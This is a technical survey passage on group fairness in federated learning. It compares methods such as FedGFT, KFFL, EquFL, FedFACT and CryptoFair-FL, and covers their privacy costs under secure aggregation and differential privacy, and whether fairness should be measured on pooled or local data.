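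For a fairness penalty, client $k$ would send

$$v_k = \omega_k^0\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(S_k) - \omega_k^1\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(T_k),$$

and the squared length of $v = \sum_k v_k$ approximates the squared MMD. The server returns $2v$, and each client trains on $2v\cdot v_k(\theta)$ with $2v$ fixed. This is FedGFT with $D$ signed gaps instead of one.

Unlike sending scores, sending averages adds no sampling noise beyond that in the data, because each average covers all of a client's records. The approximation does add error, with a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt D$ for each kernel value, or 0.1 when $D = 100$. This error can't make a fair model look unfair, because if women and men have the same pooled distribution, all $D$ gaps are zero whichever waves the server drew. But with too few waves, two different distributions may look nearly the same.

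*Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes KFFL, a method that uses random features. Its penalty is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on the sensitive attribute. The criterion also works for attributes such as age that do not divide people into two groups.

With two groups, it equals the squared MMD times a constant proportional to $q^2(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of women. The same difference in scores therefore counts about an eighth as much when women make up 10% of the pooled data as when they make up half, and a developer would have to raise $\lambda$ to compensate.

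KFFL trains with an algorithm called FedProxGrad, which handles the prediction loss and the fairness penalty in separate steps. Arif (2025), in *DS FedProxGrad*, notes that the original analysis proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, with the neighbourhood's size depending on the noise in the gradients, and offers an improved analysis of a generalised version. Arif and colleagues also propose KFFL-TD, a time-delayed variant that needs fewer communication rounds. Clients that use older summaries to save rounds risk the same overshoot that an outdated gap can cause.

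### No additional exchange: EquFL

EquFL, by Yu and colleagues, avoids the coupling between clients by computing the fairness term entirely on the server, using artificial records. The clients send only what FedAvg requires.

To construct the artificial records, the server picks an earlier and a later model from the shared models it has saved. It trains the earlier model on the current records for a few steps and measures how far the result is from the later model. It then changes the records to reduce this distance, and repeats this with other pairs. The correction is the gradient of a fairness loss on these records. On census data, fairness improved sharply as the number of records rose to 1,000, but little beyond that.

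The artificial records include the sensitive attribute as a feature, but the procedure requires only that training on them lead to similar parameters, not that they reproduce the distribution of the model's scores in each group. The paper's second theorem assumes that the fairness gradient on the artificial records is close to the one on the clients' data. It then shows that a single corrected update has a lower fairness loss than the FedAvg update from the same starting model.

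In their first theorem, Yu and colleagues state that EquFL converges to the same optimal model as FedAvg. They present this as evidence that the method preserves accuracy, but it also means that any fairness gain eventually disappears. They assume strong convexity, so there is only one optimal model, and EquFL ends with the same parity gap as FedAvg. The theorem applies only if the weight of the correction shrinks towards zero over the rounds. In the experiments the weight stayed at 1, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the correction could have a lasting effect.

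The fairness losses are also substitutes for the fairness measures themselves. For statistical parity, EquFL compares the groups' average prediction losses instead of their approval rates. If 40% of women and 60% of men repay, a model that predicts everyone correctly has zero loss in both groups but a parity gap of 20 percentage points.

### Which method covers which penalty?

| Method | Fairness term | Exchanged each round besides the model | Main requirement | Guarantee |
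|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGFT | Gap in any proper metric | One number each way | Every client reports its contribution | Gradient approaches zero with one local step per round |
| FedFACT | Limits on pooled and local gaps | Eight multipliers for two groups and two classes | Clients nearly find the best model for the current multipliers | Average model is close to an equilibrium |
| Function tracking | Squared MMD | 50 to 100 scores per group | Fresh, representative samples | FedAvg's convergence carries over |
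| KFFL | Dependence between output and attribute | Averages of random features | Shared random features | Gradient becomes small, up to a noise level |
| EquFL | Any loss the server can compute on artificial records | Nothing | Artificial records give nearly the right fairness gradient | Each corrected step is fairer than FedAvg's |

FedGFT is enough for a lender that makes yes-no decisions and wants equal approval rates across groups. If different banks apply different cut-offs to the same score, function tracking or random features can be used to compare the groups' whole score distributions, though they add overhead.

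None of the five methods directly minimises the calibration gap. FedGFT requires a proper metric, and calibration is not one. "Calibration" in FedFACT's title refers to adjusting a classifier, not to the fairness criterion. EquFL comes closest. Yu and colleagues report that it lowered the calibration gap between women and men from 0.034 to 0.022 when predicting income. But its loss compares people who actually have a positive outcome, such as applicants who repay a loan, whereas calibration compares people for whom the model predicts one, such as applicants who get a loan.

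With a direct method, clients would have to share the number of approved people in each group and their repayment rate. In the earlier example, where 70% of 50 approved women repay, every bank could work out from these figures that approving one more woman raises the pooled repayment rate if her probability of repaying is above 70% and lowers it if it is below. This is difficult in practice when the model approves very few women, because the rate then has a small denominator. Each approval changes the rate a great deal, so a factor computed at the start of the round soon becomes misleading.

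Mutual information would be easier to train. For yes-no decisions, it depends on the model only through the two pooled approval rates, which the server can compute from the clients' counts. Distances that require finding the best test function are harder, because that function can change abruptly. In the earlier cut-off example, a small change in the model could move the largest pooled gap from one cut-off to another, and clients would then correct the wrong one for the rest of the round.

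## How much privacy does the exchange cost?

Clients keep their records, but the summaries they send to train with a pooled penalty still contain information about the people in those records. The amount of information depends on whether a client sends counts, rates or individual scores.

### What counts, rates and scores reveal

Before training, clients usually report how many people from each group are in their data. Rychener and colleagues call this exchange "generally uncontroversial", which seems right for a bank with thousands of customers of each gender. But if a client reports its counts again after one person joins, the change reveals that person's group.

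Even a single parity gap can reveal someone's group. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers companies whose model developers are not allowed to see attributes such as gender, but can ask a compliance team for a model's parity gap. Suppose the test data contain 40 women and 60 men, and the developers submit a model that approves only one person, Alex. The gap, women's approval rate minus men's, is $1/40 = +0.025$ if Alex is a woman and $-1/60 \approx -0.017$ if Alex is a man.

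Such a model would look suspicious, but two realistic models that differ only in their decision about Alex reveal the same information, because the difference between their gaps is again $+0.025$ or $-0.017$. With $n$ people in the data, the gaps of about $n$ suitably varied models give a system of linear equations that determines everyone's group. If the smaller group has only $m$ members, the number of queries needed is on the order of $m\log(n/m)$. For 50 people among 10,000, that is a few hundred, up to a constant factor.

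In federated training, the server is in a similar position to the developers. It controls which model clients evaluate, and with FedGFT it receives every client's contribution to the gap in each round. But to single out Alex, it would need Alex's features, which a server without data of its own may not have.

Function tracking sends every client a list of women's scores and a list of men's scores. Anyone with these lists and the shared model who knows a person's features can compute that person's score and look for a match. An exact match suggests that the person is in the data and reveals their group. If the fairness criterion is equal opportunity, it also reveals that the person repaid. Rychener and colleagues consider the potential leakage minimal, especially since adding noise can protect the scores.

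### Secure aggregation

A server that needs only a total does not have to see the individual contributions. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that hides them, because a phone's update to a typing model can reveal which words its owner typed. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total.

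Suppose three banks approve 30, 5 and 12 women, and all calculations keep only the last two digits.

| Bank | True count | Random numbers | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +71, +18 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | −71, +40 | 74 |
| 3 | 12 | −18, −40 | 54 |

The messages add up to 147, whose last two digits, 47, are the true total. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

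If Bank 3 lost its connection before sending its message, its random numbers would not cancel. In the full protocol, clients therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets, which the remaining clients can use to help the server remove the leftover numbers. The protocol works even if a third of the clients drop out. However, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) notes that the server's computing work grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits one run to hundreds of users. That is enough for a group of banks, but a system with millions of phones has to divide them into batches.

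Secure aggregation suits most of the methods above because they need only sums across clients: group totals, FedGFT's contributions to the gap and KFFL's averages of random features. A list of individual scores can't be combined this way, but clients could replace it with a histogram, since the counts of women and men in each narrow score range can be summed.

The total can leak information no matter how well the protocol hides each client's contribution. If a model approves only Alex, the pooled gap reveals Alex's group. If only two banks take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's exactly.

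### Differential privacy

Adding random noise limits what the total itself reveals. *Differential privacy* specifies how much noise is enough. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people in a dataset. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's record never makes any outcome more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome can become more than about 11% more likely, while at $\varepsilon = 5$, an outcome can become about 148 times as likely. A common relaxation allows the probability to exceed this limit by a small amount $\delta$.

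If the group totals $N_0$ and $N_1$ are public and fixed, one record can change the signed parity gap by at most $1/N_0 + 1/N_1$. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of this maximum divided by $\varepsilon$ is enough. With 1,000 women, 1,000 men and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scale is 0.02, or two percentage points. With 20 women and 1,000 men, it is 51 points, which makes the reported gap useless. The size of the smaller group mostly determines the noise, and that group is often the one the penalty is supposed to protect.

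Training needs a new answer in every round, so the privacy loss accumulates. Adding up the losses from 100 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a total of 10. A sharper standard bound gives 6.3, with an additional $\delta$ of one in a million. Keeping the total at 1 under this bound limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.018 per round, which raises the noise scale for 1,000 women and 1,000 men to about 11 percentage points. With 100,000 of each, it would be about 0.1 percentage points.

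Secure aggregation reduces the noise needed because the server sees only the sum of the clients' messages, so only the sum has to be private. Without it, every message needs enough noise to protect the people behind it. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes privacy for the sum alone as a weaker requirement. With 100 clients and Gaussian noise, each can add a tenth of the noise it would need alone, because the standard deviation of the total is ten times that of one client's noise. However, each client then depends on the others to add their share.

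### Noise on shared scores acts as a wider kernel

Noise affects function tracking differently, because the clients put it on individual scores before comparing them with a kernel. Let $\xi$ be the noise added to a shared score. Averaged over the noise, a client comparing its own score $x$ with the noisy score $y + \xi$ obtains

$$\tilde\kappa(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x,\,y+\xi).$$

Proposition 5.2 of Rychener and colleagues shows that $\tilde\kappa$ is a valid kernel if $\kappa$ depends only on $x-y$ and the noise has the distribution of a difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Gaussian and Laplace noise both meet the second condition. The clients' gradients at the start of a round therefore add up, on average, to the exact gradient of a squared MMD with $\tilde\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$ as the kernel.

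If both the kernel and the noise are Gaussian, the new kernel is also Gaussian, only wider (Corollary 5.3). For a kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/(2s^2)}$ of width $s$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, working out the average gives

$$\tilde\kappa(x,y) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\; e^{-(x-y)^2/(2(s^2+\sigma^2))}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the width grows to $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ and the height falls to $0.1/0.22 \approx 0.45$ of the original. Both changes weaken the penalty, for example when all women have one score and all men another.

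| Distance between the two scores | Squared MMD, exact scores | Squared MMD, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.87 |

With the wider kernel, the same $\lambda$ penalises the model only about a ninth as much at a distance of 0.1. A developer can raise $\lambda$ to compensate, but this also amplifies the random errors in the gradient. The wider kernel has an advantage at a distance of 0.6, because its gradient still pulls the groups together there. The original penalty is almost flat at that distance, so its gradient is close to zero.

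However, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 offers little protection. One person's score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so Laplace noise of this size gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 7 for each shared score. At that level, changing one person's score can make some outcomes more than 1,000 times as likely. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard deviation would have to be 1.4, which is larger than the whole range of scores. Rychener and colleagues ran their experiments without privacy noise, so they did not test how well function tracking works at either noise level.

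### Xue and Yu: the price of privacy and fairness together

*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) calculates how much accuracy a classifier loses when it must limit the pooled parity gap and every message must be differentially private. Each client (which the paper calls a "server") protects its own messages, so nobody has to trust the central server. The paper's algorithm, FDP-Fair, has two steps, and each client uses half of its records for each step.

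1. For each group, every client estimates the group's fraction of the records and the probability of a positive label given a person's features. It adds Gaussian noise to the fractions and random Gaussian curves to the estimated functions. The central server combines the results as weighted averages.
2. The clients help the central server find the cut-offs. As in the version of FedFACT that adjusts decisions after training, the most accurate fair classifier raises the cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other, so only the size of this shift remains to be found.

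To choose the shift, the central server needs the parity gap at many possible shifts. If clients counted the people beyond each of 1,024 cut-offs separately, the same person could appear in all 1,024 counts, and each count would weaken that person's privacy. Clients instead arrange their counts in a binary tree, which divides the range into halves, then quarters, and so on. With ten levels, each person appears in only ten counts, and the number of people beyond any cut-off is the sum of at most ten counts.

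Xue and Yu bound the *excess risk*, which measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one under the same fairness limit. For $S$ clients with $N$ records each, the bound is the sum of four terms, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source of the excess risk | Rate | With $\beta=\gamma=1$, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify | $(SN)^{-\beta(1+\gamma)/(2\beta+d)}$ | $(SN)^{-1/2}$ |
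| Privacy in classification | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\beta(1+\gamma)/(2\beta+2d)}$ | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-1/3}$ |
| Fairness without privacy | $(SN)^{-(1+\gamma)/(2\gamma)}$ | $(SN)^{-1}$ |
| Privacy in the fairness step | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-(1+\gamma)/(2\gamma)}$ | $(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-1}$ |

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the probability of a positive label varies with them. $\gamma$ describes how fast the fraction of people within a given distance of the cut-off shrinks as that distance shrinks. The last two parts disappear if the most accurate classifier already meets the fairness limit.

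In the example in the last column, the two fairness parts shrink much faster than the other two because the fairness step estimates only one number, the shift, while classification requires estimating a function of the features. Most of the privacy cost then comes from learning the classifier.

The privacy parts depend on $SN^2$, so dividing the same records among more clients makes them worse. Spreading 7,200 records over five clients instead of one reduces $SN^2$ to a fifth of its value. In Xue and Yu's simulations with 7,200 records, the error rose as the number of clients increased from one to five.

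In another simulation, four to six clients held 2,000 records each and $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.75 to 10. Without a fairness limit, the best possible classifier would have had a parity gap of 0.56. FDP-Fair generally kept the gap below the chosen limit, and its error fell as $\varepsilon$ or the number of clients grew. Results were similar on Adult and on a law school admissions dataset, but Xue and Yu ran FDP-Fair with a single client on those datasets, so only the simulations test it across multiple clients.

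The method also assumes that all clients draw their records from the same distribution. Under this assumption, each client's gap equals the pooled gap apart from chance, so the central server can estimate the pooled gap as a weighted sum of the clients' gaps. In the admissions table, the same calculation would miss the entire gap. The central server could calculate it correctly by adding the counts in the trees across clients before dividing. But the first step also averages the clients' estimates, so the guarantees would need a new proof. Xue and Yu leave clients with different distributions to future work.

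### Can clients prove that the model is fair?

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes CryptoFair-FL, in which each client counts the women and men whom the model approves and rejects. The client adds noise to these four counts and encrypts them so that the server can add them up across clients without decrypting them. A quorum of clients then decrypts only the totals. Because the server adds the counts before anyone divides them, the result is an estimate of the true pooled gap, even if the clients differ. However, a client's counts could be false, and encryption makes this harder to notice.

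Each client also supplies a *range proof*, a cryptographic proof that its count lies between zero and its number of records. The range proof doesn't show that the count is correct. A bank with 100 customers that approved 20 women could report 60 and pass the check.

Ali and colleagues also state a lower bound on the privacy cost. Verifying the parity gap to within $\tau$ requires

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2}{\tau\,\min\{N_0,N_1\}}.$$

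For a tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000 people in the smaller group, this is 0.04. The order of magnitude matches that of the Laplace noise above, which has a scale of roughly $1/(\varepsilon\min\{N_0,N_1\})$. However, the factor of 2 is unreliable, because the theorem doesn't specify how certain the verification has to be and its proof covers only tolerances smaller than one person's effect on the gap. The separate theorem on CryptoFair-FL's own privacy has a more serious problem, which is that its stated $\varepsilon$ is too small when there are many clients. The main term of that $\varepsilon$ is inversely proportional to the number of clients, but the standard deviation of their combined noise grows only with the square root of that number.

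With 100 clients, one CryptoFair-FL verification took 187 seconds, compared with 91,472 seconds, or about 25 hours, for a simple encrypted version that checks clients in pairs. This comparison exaggerates the method's advantage, since adding 100 encrypted numbers takes only 99 additions and no pairwise checks. With 50 clients and an image-recognition network, CryptoFair-FL transmitted 10.8 gigabytes per round, 2.3 times as much as FedAvg. On intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, it reduced the parity gap between white and non-white patients from 0.231 to 0.031, while applying fairness constraints at each hospital separately reduced it only to 0.142.

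Dishonest clients can also exploit the fairness correction. In *Fairis* (2026), Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues prove that a client can gain weight in FairFed by training a biased model whose fairness gap matches the pooled gap. Their remedy still assumes that clients report their gaps honestly.

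## Should fairness be measured on the pooled data at all?

Clients need to exchange information about groups, and give up some privacy, only if they want the model to be fair on the pooled data. If each client instead wants a model that is fair on its own data, the local penalty is the right one, and unmodified FedAvg can train the model. Rychener and colleagues, whose method aims for fairness on the pooled data, warn that global fairness "is not always the right choice" and recommend choosing the criterion case by case.

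### The case for the pooled data

Anyone who wants to know whether women have a harder time getting a loan has to look at all the lenders together. In the earlier two-bank example, each bank treats women and men alike, yet overall only 26% of women get a loan, compared with 74% of men.

The pooled gap can be zero even when the clients are biased, because opposite biases cancel. In one of Hamman and Dutta's examples, the model approves only men at one client and only women at the other. A woman rejected by the first client benefits from the second client's preference for women only if she can apply there too. Borrowers may have that choice, but hospital patients often do not. A defender of global fairness can reply that the remedy is to limit each client's gap as well. Dropping the pooled measure would not help, since no local limit would reveal the 48-point gap between the two banks.

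The pooled gap also depends on which clients participate. If Bank 2 left the federation, the gap would fall from 48 points to zero, even though neither bank had changed any decisions. The pooled gap therefore describes discrimination in a whole population only if the participating clients serve most of that population.

### The case for each client's own data

In *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021) argue for local fairness with the example of a hospital system that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients. The hospitals have different patient populations, and fairness at each one matters "because that's where the model will be deployed". Overestimating the risk for Black patients at one hospital does not excuse underestimating it at another.

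Duan and colleagues want hospital networks to meet both standards, and say the law requires a network to be fair to everyone it serves. For the legal claim, they cite only a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2022, which does not establish a legal duty.

If local fairness is the aim, the average of the local penalties, $\sum_k \nu_k\,\rho(D_k)$, splits by construction. But it lets a large client's fairness hide a small client's unfairness. If a client with 1% of the records has a parity gap of 0.5, this adds only 0.0025 to the average squared gap. Cui and colleagues therefore give each client a "fairness budget" $\epsilon_k$ that its own gap $|g_k|$ must not exceed. Such limits also split, because each client can have its own multiplier $\mu_k$:

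$$\sum_k \Big(\nu_k L_k + \mu_k\big(|g_k| - \epsilon_k\big)\Big).$$

Client $k$ raises $\mu_k$ while its gap is over budget, and needs no information about any other client's gap.

FCFL, the method of Cui and colleagues, nevertheless couples the clients because it also aims for client fairness. It first minimises the loss of the worst-off client, then lowers the average loss without raising any client's loss. It replaces the maximum loss with the smooth approximation $\delta \ln \sum_k e^{L_k/\delta}$, which exceeds the true maximum by at most $\delta \ln K$. The gradient of this approximation weights each client in proportion to $e^{L_k/\delta}$. For two clients with losses of 0.5 and 0.3, and $\delta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Neither client can compute its weight alone, because each weight depends on both losses. FCFL combines the clients' budget violations in the same way,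 although separate multipliers would have avoided that part of the coupling.

The two-bank example is an argument against local fairness, because women get about a third as many loans as men even though each bank passes the local test. The banks could reply that Bank 2's customers have higher incomes, and that a bank can decide only about the people who apply to it.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on why approval rates differ between clients. One criterion that Rychener and colleagues list, *conditional statistical parity*, compares the groups only among people who share certain features. Local fairness is the same requirement with the client as the shared feature. That makes sense if the client reflects a legitimate reason to decide differently. For example, a cancer hospital should classify a larger share of its patients as high-risk than an eye clinic, whatever the gender mix at each.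 It makes less sense if women are at the stricter bank because the lenient one never advertised to them. The scores alone don't show which situation applies, so someone has to judge whether the client is an acceptable explanation for the gap.

### One model or several?

A client that cares only about its own data may also do better with its own model. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a group-fairness constraint to the shared objective leads to suboptimal accuracy when clients' distributions differ. In its method, each client applies the constraint locally during federated training and obtains a personalised model. In experiments on benchmark and synthetic data, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than non-personalised methods.

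An extreme example shows where the advantage can come from. Suppose two clients are equally large, and women make up 80% of Client 1 and 20% of Client 2. Every woman repays her loan, no man does, and the model's only input is gender. To satisfy statistical parity at a client, the model must approve the same fraction $r$ of women and men there.

- At Client 1, accuracy is $0.8r + 0.2(1-r)$. Approving everyone is best and gives 80%.
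- At Client 2, accuracy is $0.2r + 0.8(1-r)$. Rejecting everyone is best and also gives 80%.
- A shared model has to use the same $r$ at both clients, so its average accuracy is 50% for every $r$.

Personalisation raises accuracy by 30 points, and both clients remain perfectly fair on their own data. But Client 1, where everyone gets a loan, has 80% of the women and 20% of the men. The pooled approval rates are therefore 80% for women and 20% for men, a gap of 60 points, whereas the shared model had no pooled gap.

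Personalised models can thus achieve local fairness with less loss of accuracy by widening the composition part of the pooled gap. The wider gap is a serious objection if the clients are banks in the same market, but not if they are hospitals with different specialities. To satisfy both local and pooled fairness, the two clients would have to use the same $r$ again, and accuracy would fall back to 50%.

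### The price of demanding both

On real data, the loss in accuracy is usually much smaller, because models use more information about people than their gender. Duan and colleagues calculate this loss with a *linear programme*, a problem in which the objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve it exactly.

For equalized odds, the variables are the rates $z_{ak}^y$ at which the final decisions are correct for members of group $a$ at client $k$ whose true class is $y$. Let $p_{ak}^y$ be the fraction of all records that belong to this combination, and $\omega_k^{a,y}$ client $k$'s share of all members of group $a$ in class $y$. The programme maximises accuracy,

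$$\max_z \; \sum_{y,a,k} p_{ak}^y\, z_{ak}^y,$$

subject to a pooled limit for every class and a local limit for every class and client:

$$\Big|\sum_k \omega_k^{0,y} z_{0k}^y - \sum_k \omega_k^{1,y} z_{1k}^y\Big| \le \epsilon_0, \qquad \big|z_{0k}^y - z_{1k}^y\big| \le \epsilon_k.$$

With five clients and four classes, there are 40 variables, 4 pooled limits and 20 local ones.

Duan and colleagues also restrict the rates to those a lottery can achieve, since otherwise the solution would be 100% everywhere. For each person, the lottery either keeps the trained model's prediction or assigns a fixed class regardless of the person's features. Suppose the model approves 60% of the women who repay and 80% of the men who repay. A bank can match the men's rate by keeping the model's decision for a random half of the women and approving the other half, since $0.5 \times 60\% + 50\% = 80\%$.

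The procedure needs one exchange after ordinary FedAvg training. Clients report what fraction of their records belongs to each group and class, and what fraction the model classifies correctly. The server solves the programme and sends each client its target rates, which the client uses to calculate the odds of its lotteries. For statistical parity, the programme's variables are instead the probabilities of changing one prediction into another. In both cases, the decision depends on a person's group and client as well as the model's prediction.

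Duan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They divided Adult between people with and without a PhD, and used statistical parity between women and men. They divided US census data on public health insurance by state, and used equal opportunity between white and non-white people. They divided about 10,000 images of skin lesions in four diagnostic classes into five clients by patients' age, and used equalized odds between women and men. Each active limit was 0.01. In the table, the local gap is the average over clients.

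| Dataset | Limits | Local gap | Pooled gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none (FedAvg) | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
| | pooled only | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| | local only | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% |
| | both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| Health insurance | none (FedAvg) | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| | pooled only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| | local only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| | both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
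| Skin lesions | none (FedAvg) | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| | pooled only | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| | local only | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| | both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

Once the local limits were in place, adding the pooled limit lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On the skin lesion data, the pooled limit alone lowered accuracy by half a point, but adding the local limits lowered it by another 5.5 points. On the insurance data, the pooled limit alone widened the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163. Without local limits, the programme can close the pooled gap by letting opposite gaps in different states cancel, if that is the most accurate way to close it.

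The gaps often exceed 0.01 because Duan and colleagues solved the programme on validation data and measured the results on other people. The local gaps remain the largest, as one would expect when each client has few members of some groups and classes.

On Adult, FCFL was less accurate, at 79.5%, and left larger gaps, 0.052 locally and 0.055 in the pooled data. It also needed more than 1,000 communication rounds, compared with about 10 for the linear programme.

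Duan and colleagues rearranged the skin-lesion data to see how the loss of accuracy depends on the gender mix. They kept every local limit at 0.05 and tightened the pooled limit from 0.3 to 0.05.

| Women at the five clients | Accuracy, pooled limit 0.3 | Accuracy, pooled limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at each | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 71.9% | 70.1% |

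When all clients had the same mix, the stricter pooled limit did not reduce performance, as expected when local fairness nearly guarantees global fairness. With the most uneven mix, it reduced performance by 1.8 points.

### Is this the minimum cost?

The linear programme finds the minimum loss of accuracy only among lotteries, although Duan and colleagues present their framework as a way to find the minimum. In the example above, the bank approves half the women outright, including many who will default. Lowering the cut-off for women would instead approve the highest-scoring women it had rejected. Duan and colleagues also formulate an exact version that allows such rules, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of classes.

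A retest by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the difference matters. On COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and ENEM, the linear programme reached accuracies of 64.5%, 81.1%, 85.6% and 69.0%. With both limits, the version of FedFACT that adjusts decisions after training was 1.5 to 2.8 points more accurate and had a smaller pooled gap and a smaller worst local gap on every dataset. Both methods use a person's group, so using it cannot explain FedFACT's advantage.

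These experiments also support the finding that adding a second limit reduces accuracy only slightly. FedFACT with both limits was at most 0.3 points less accurate than the better of its two single-limit versions. When Zhang and colleagues varied the relationship between group and outcome from client to client, the largest accuracy loss compared with FedAvg rose from 2.4 to 4.7 points, but adding the second limit still lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. *LoGoFair* (2025) pursues both targets in a similar way, with clients improving their local fairness under shared guidance on global fairness.

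### Both targets with less information

The linear programme needs group statistics from every client. Duan and colleagues tested on Adult what happens when clients add Laplace noise of scale $1/(n_k\varepsilon)$ to protect these statistics, where $n_k$ is the client's number of records.

| Privacy level $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Pooled gap | Local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no correction | 84.83% | 0.215 | 0.287 |
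| no noise | 81.30% | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 81.69% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 81.32% | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 82.00% | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 81.54% | 0.072 | 0.076 |

The noise reduces fairness because the server now corrects for slightly wrong gaps, but it leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method removes about three quarters of the local gap and two thirds of the pooled one. The gaps without noise differ from the earlier figures for Adult, 0.039 and 0.003, and Duan and colleagues do not explain why.

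The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the table suggests. The noise is large enough to hide a change in one reported fraction, but changing one person's record can alter four: the sizes of the record's old and new combinations of group and class, and the number of correct predictions in each. The guarantee for all the fractions together is therefore only $4\varepsilon$. In the last row this is 0.2, which is still strong protection for a single exchange.

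An earlier method, *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024), shares no group statistics. Each client limits the differences in error rates between its own groups. The server then clusters the clients' updates by how unequal the model's weights are in size, and favours clusters with more equal weights. On Adult, this reduced the pooled gap between women and men from 0.30 to 0.08 and the average local gap from 0.21 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.2%.

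Meerza and colleagues observed that biased models tend to have more unequal weights, but the inequality of the weights is an unreliable substitute for measuring the pooled gap. Rearranging a network's weights leaves their distribution unchanged but can completely change whom the model approves. In the two-bank example, the local limits would have nothing to correct, and the server could not infer from the distribution of the weights that women and men are at different banks.
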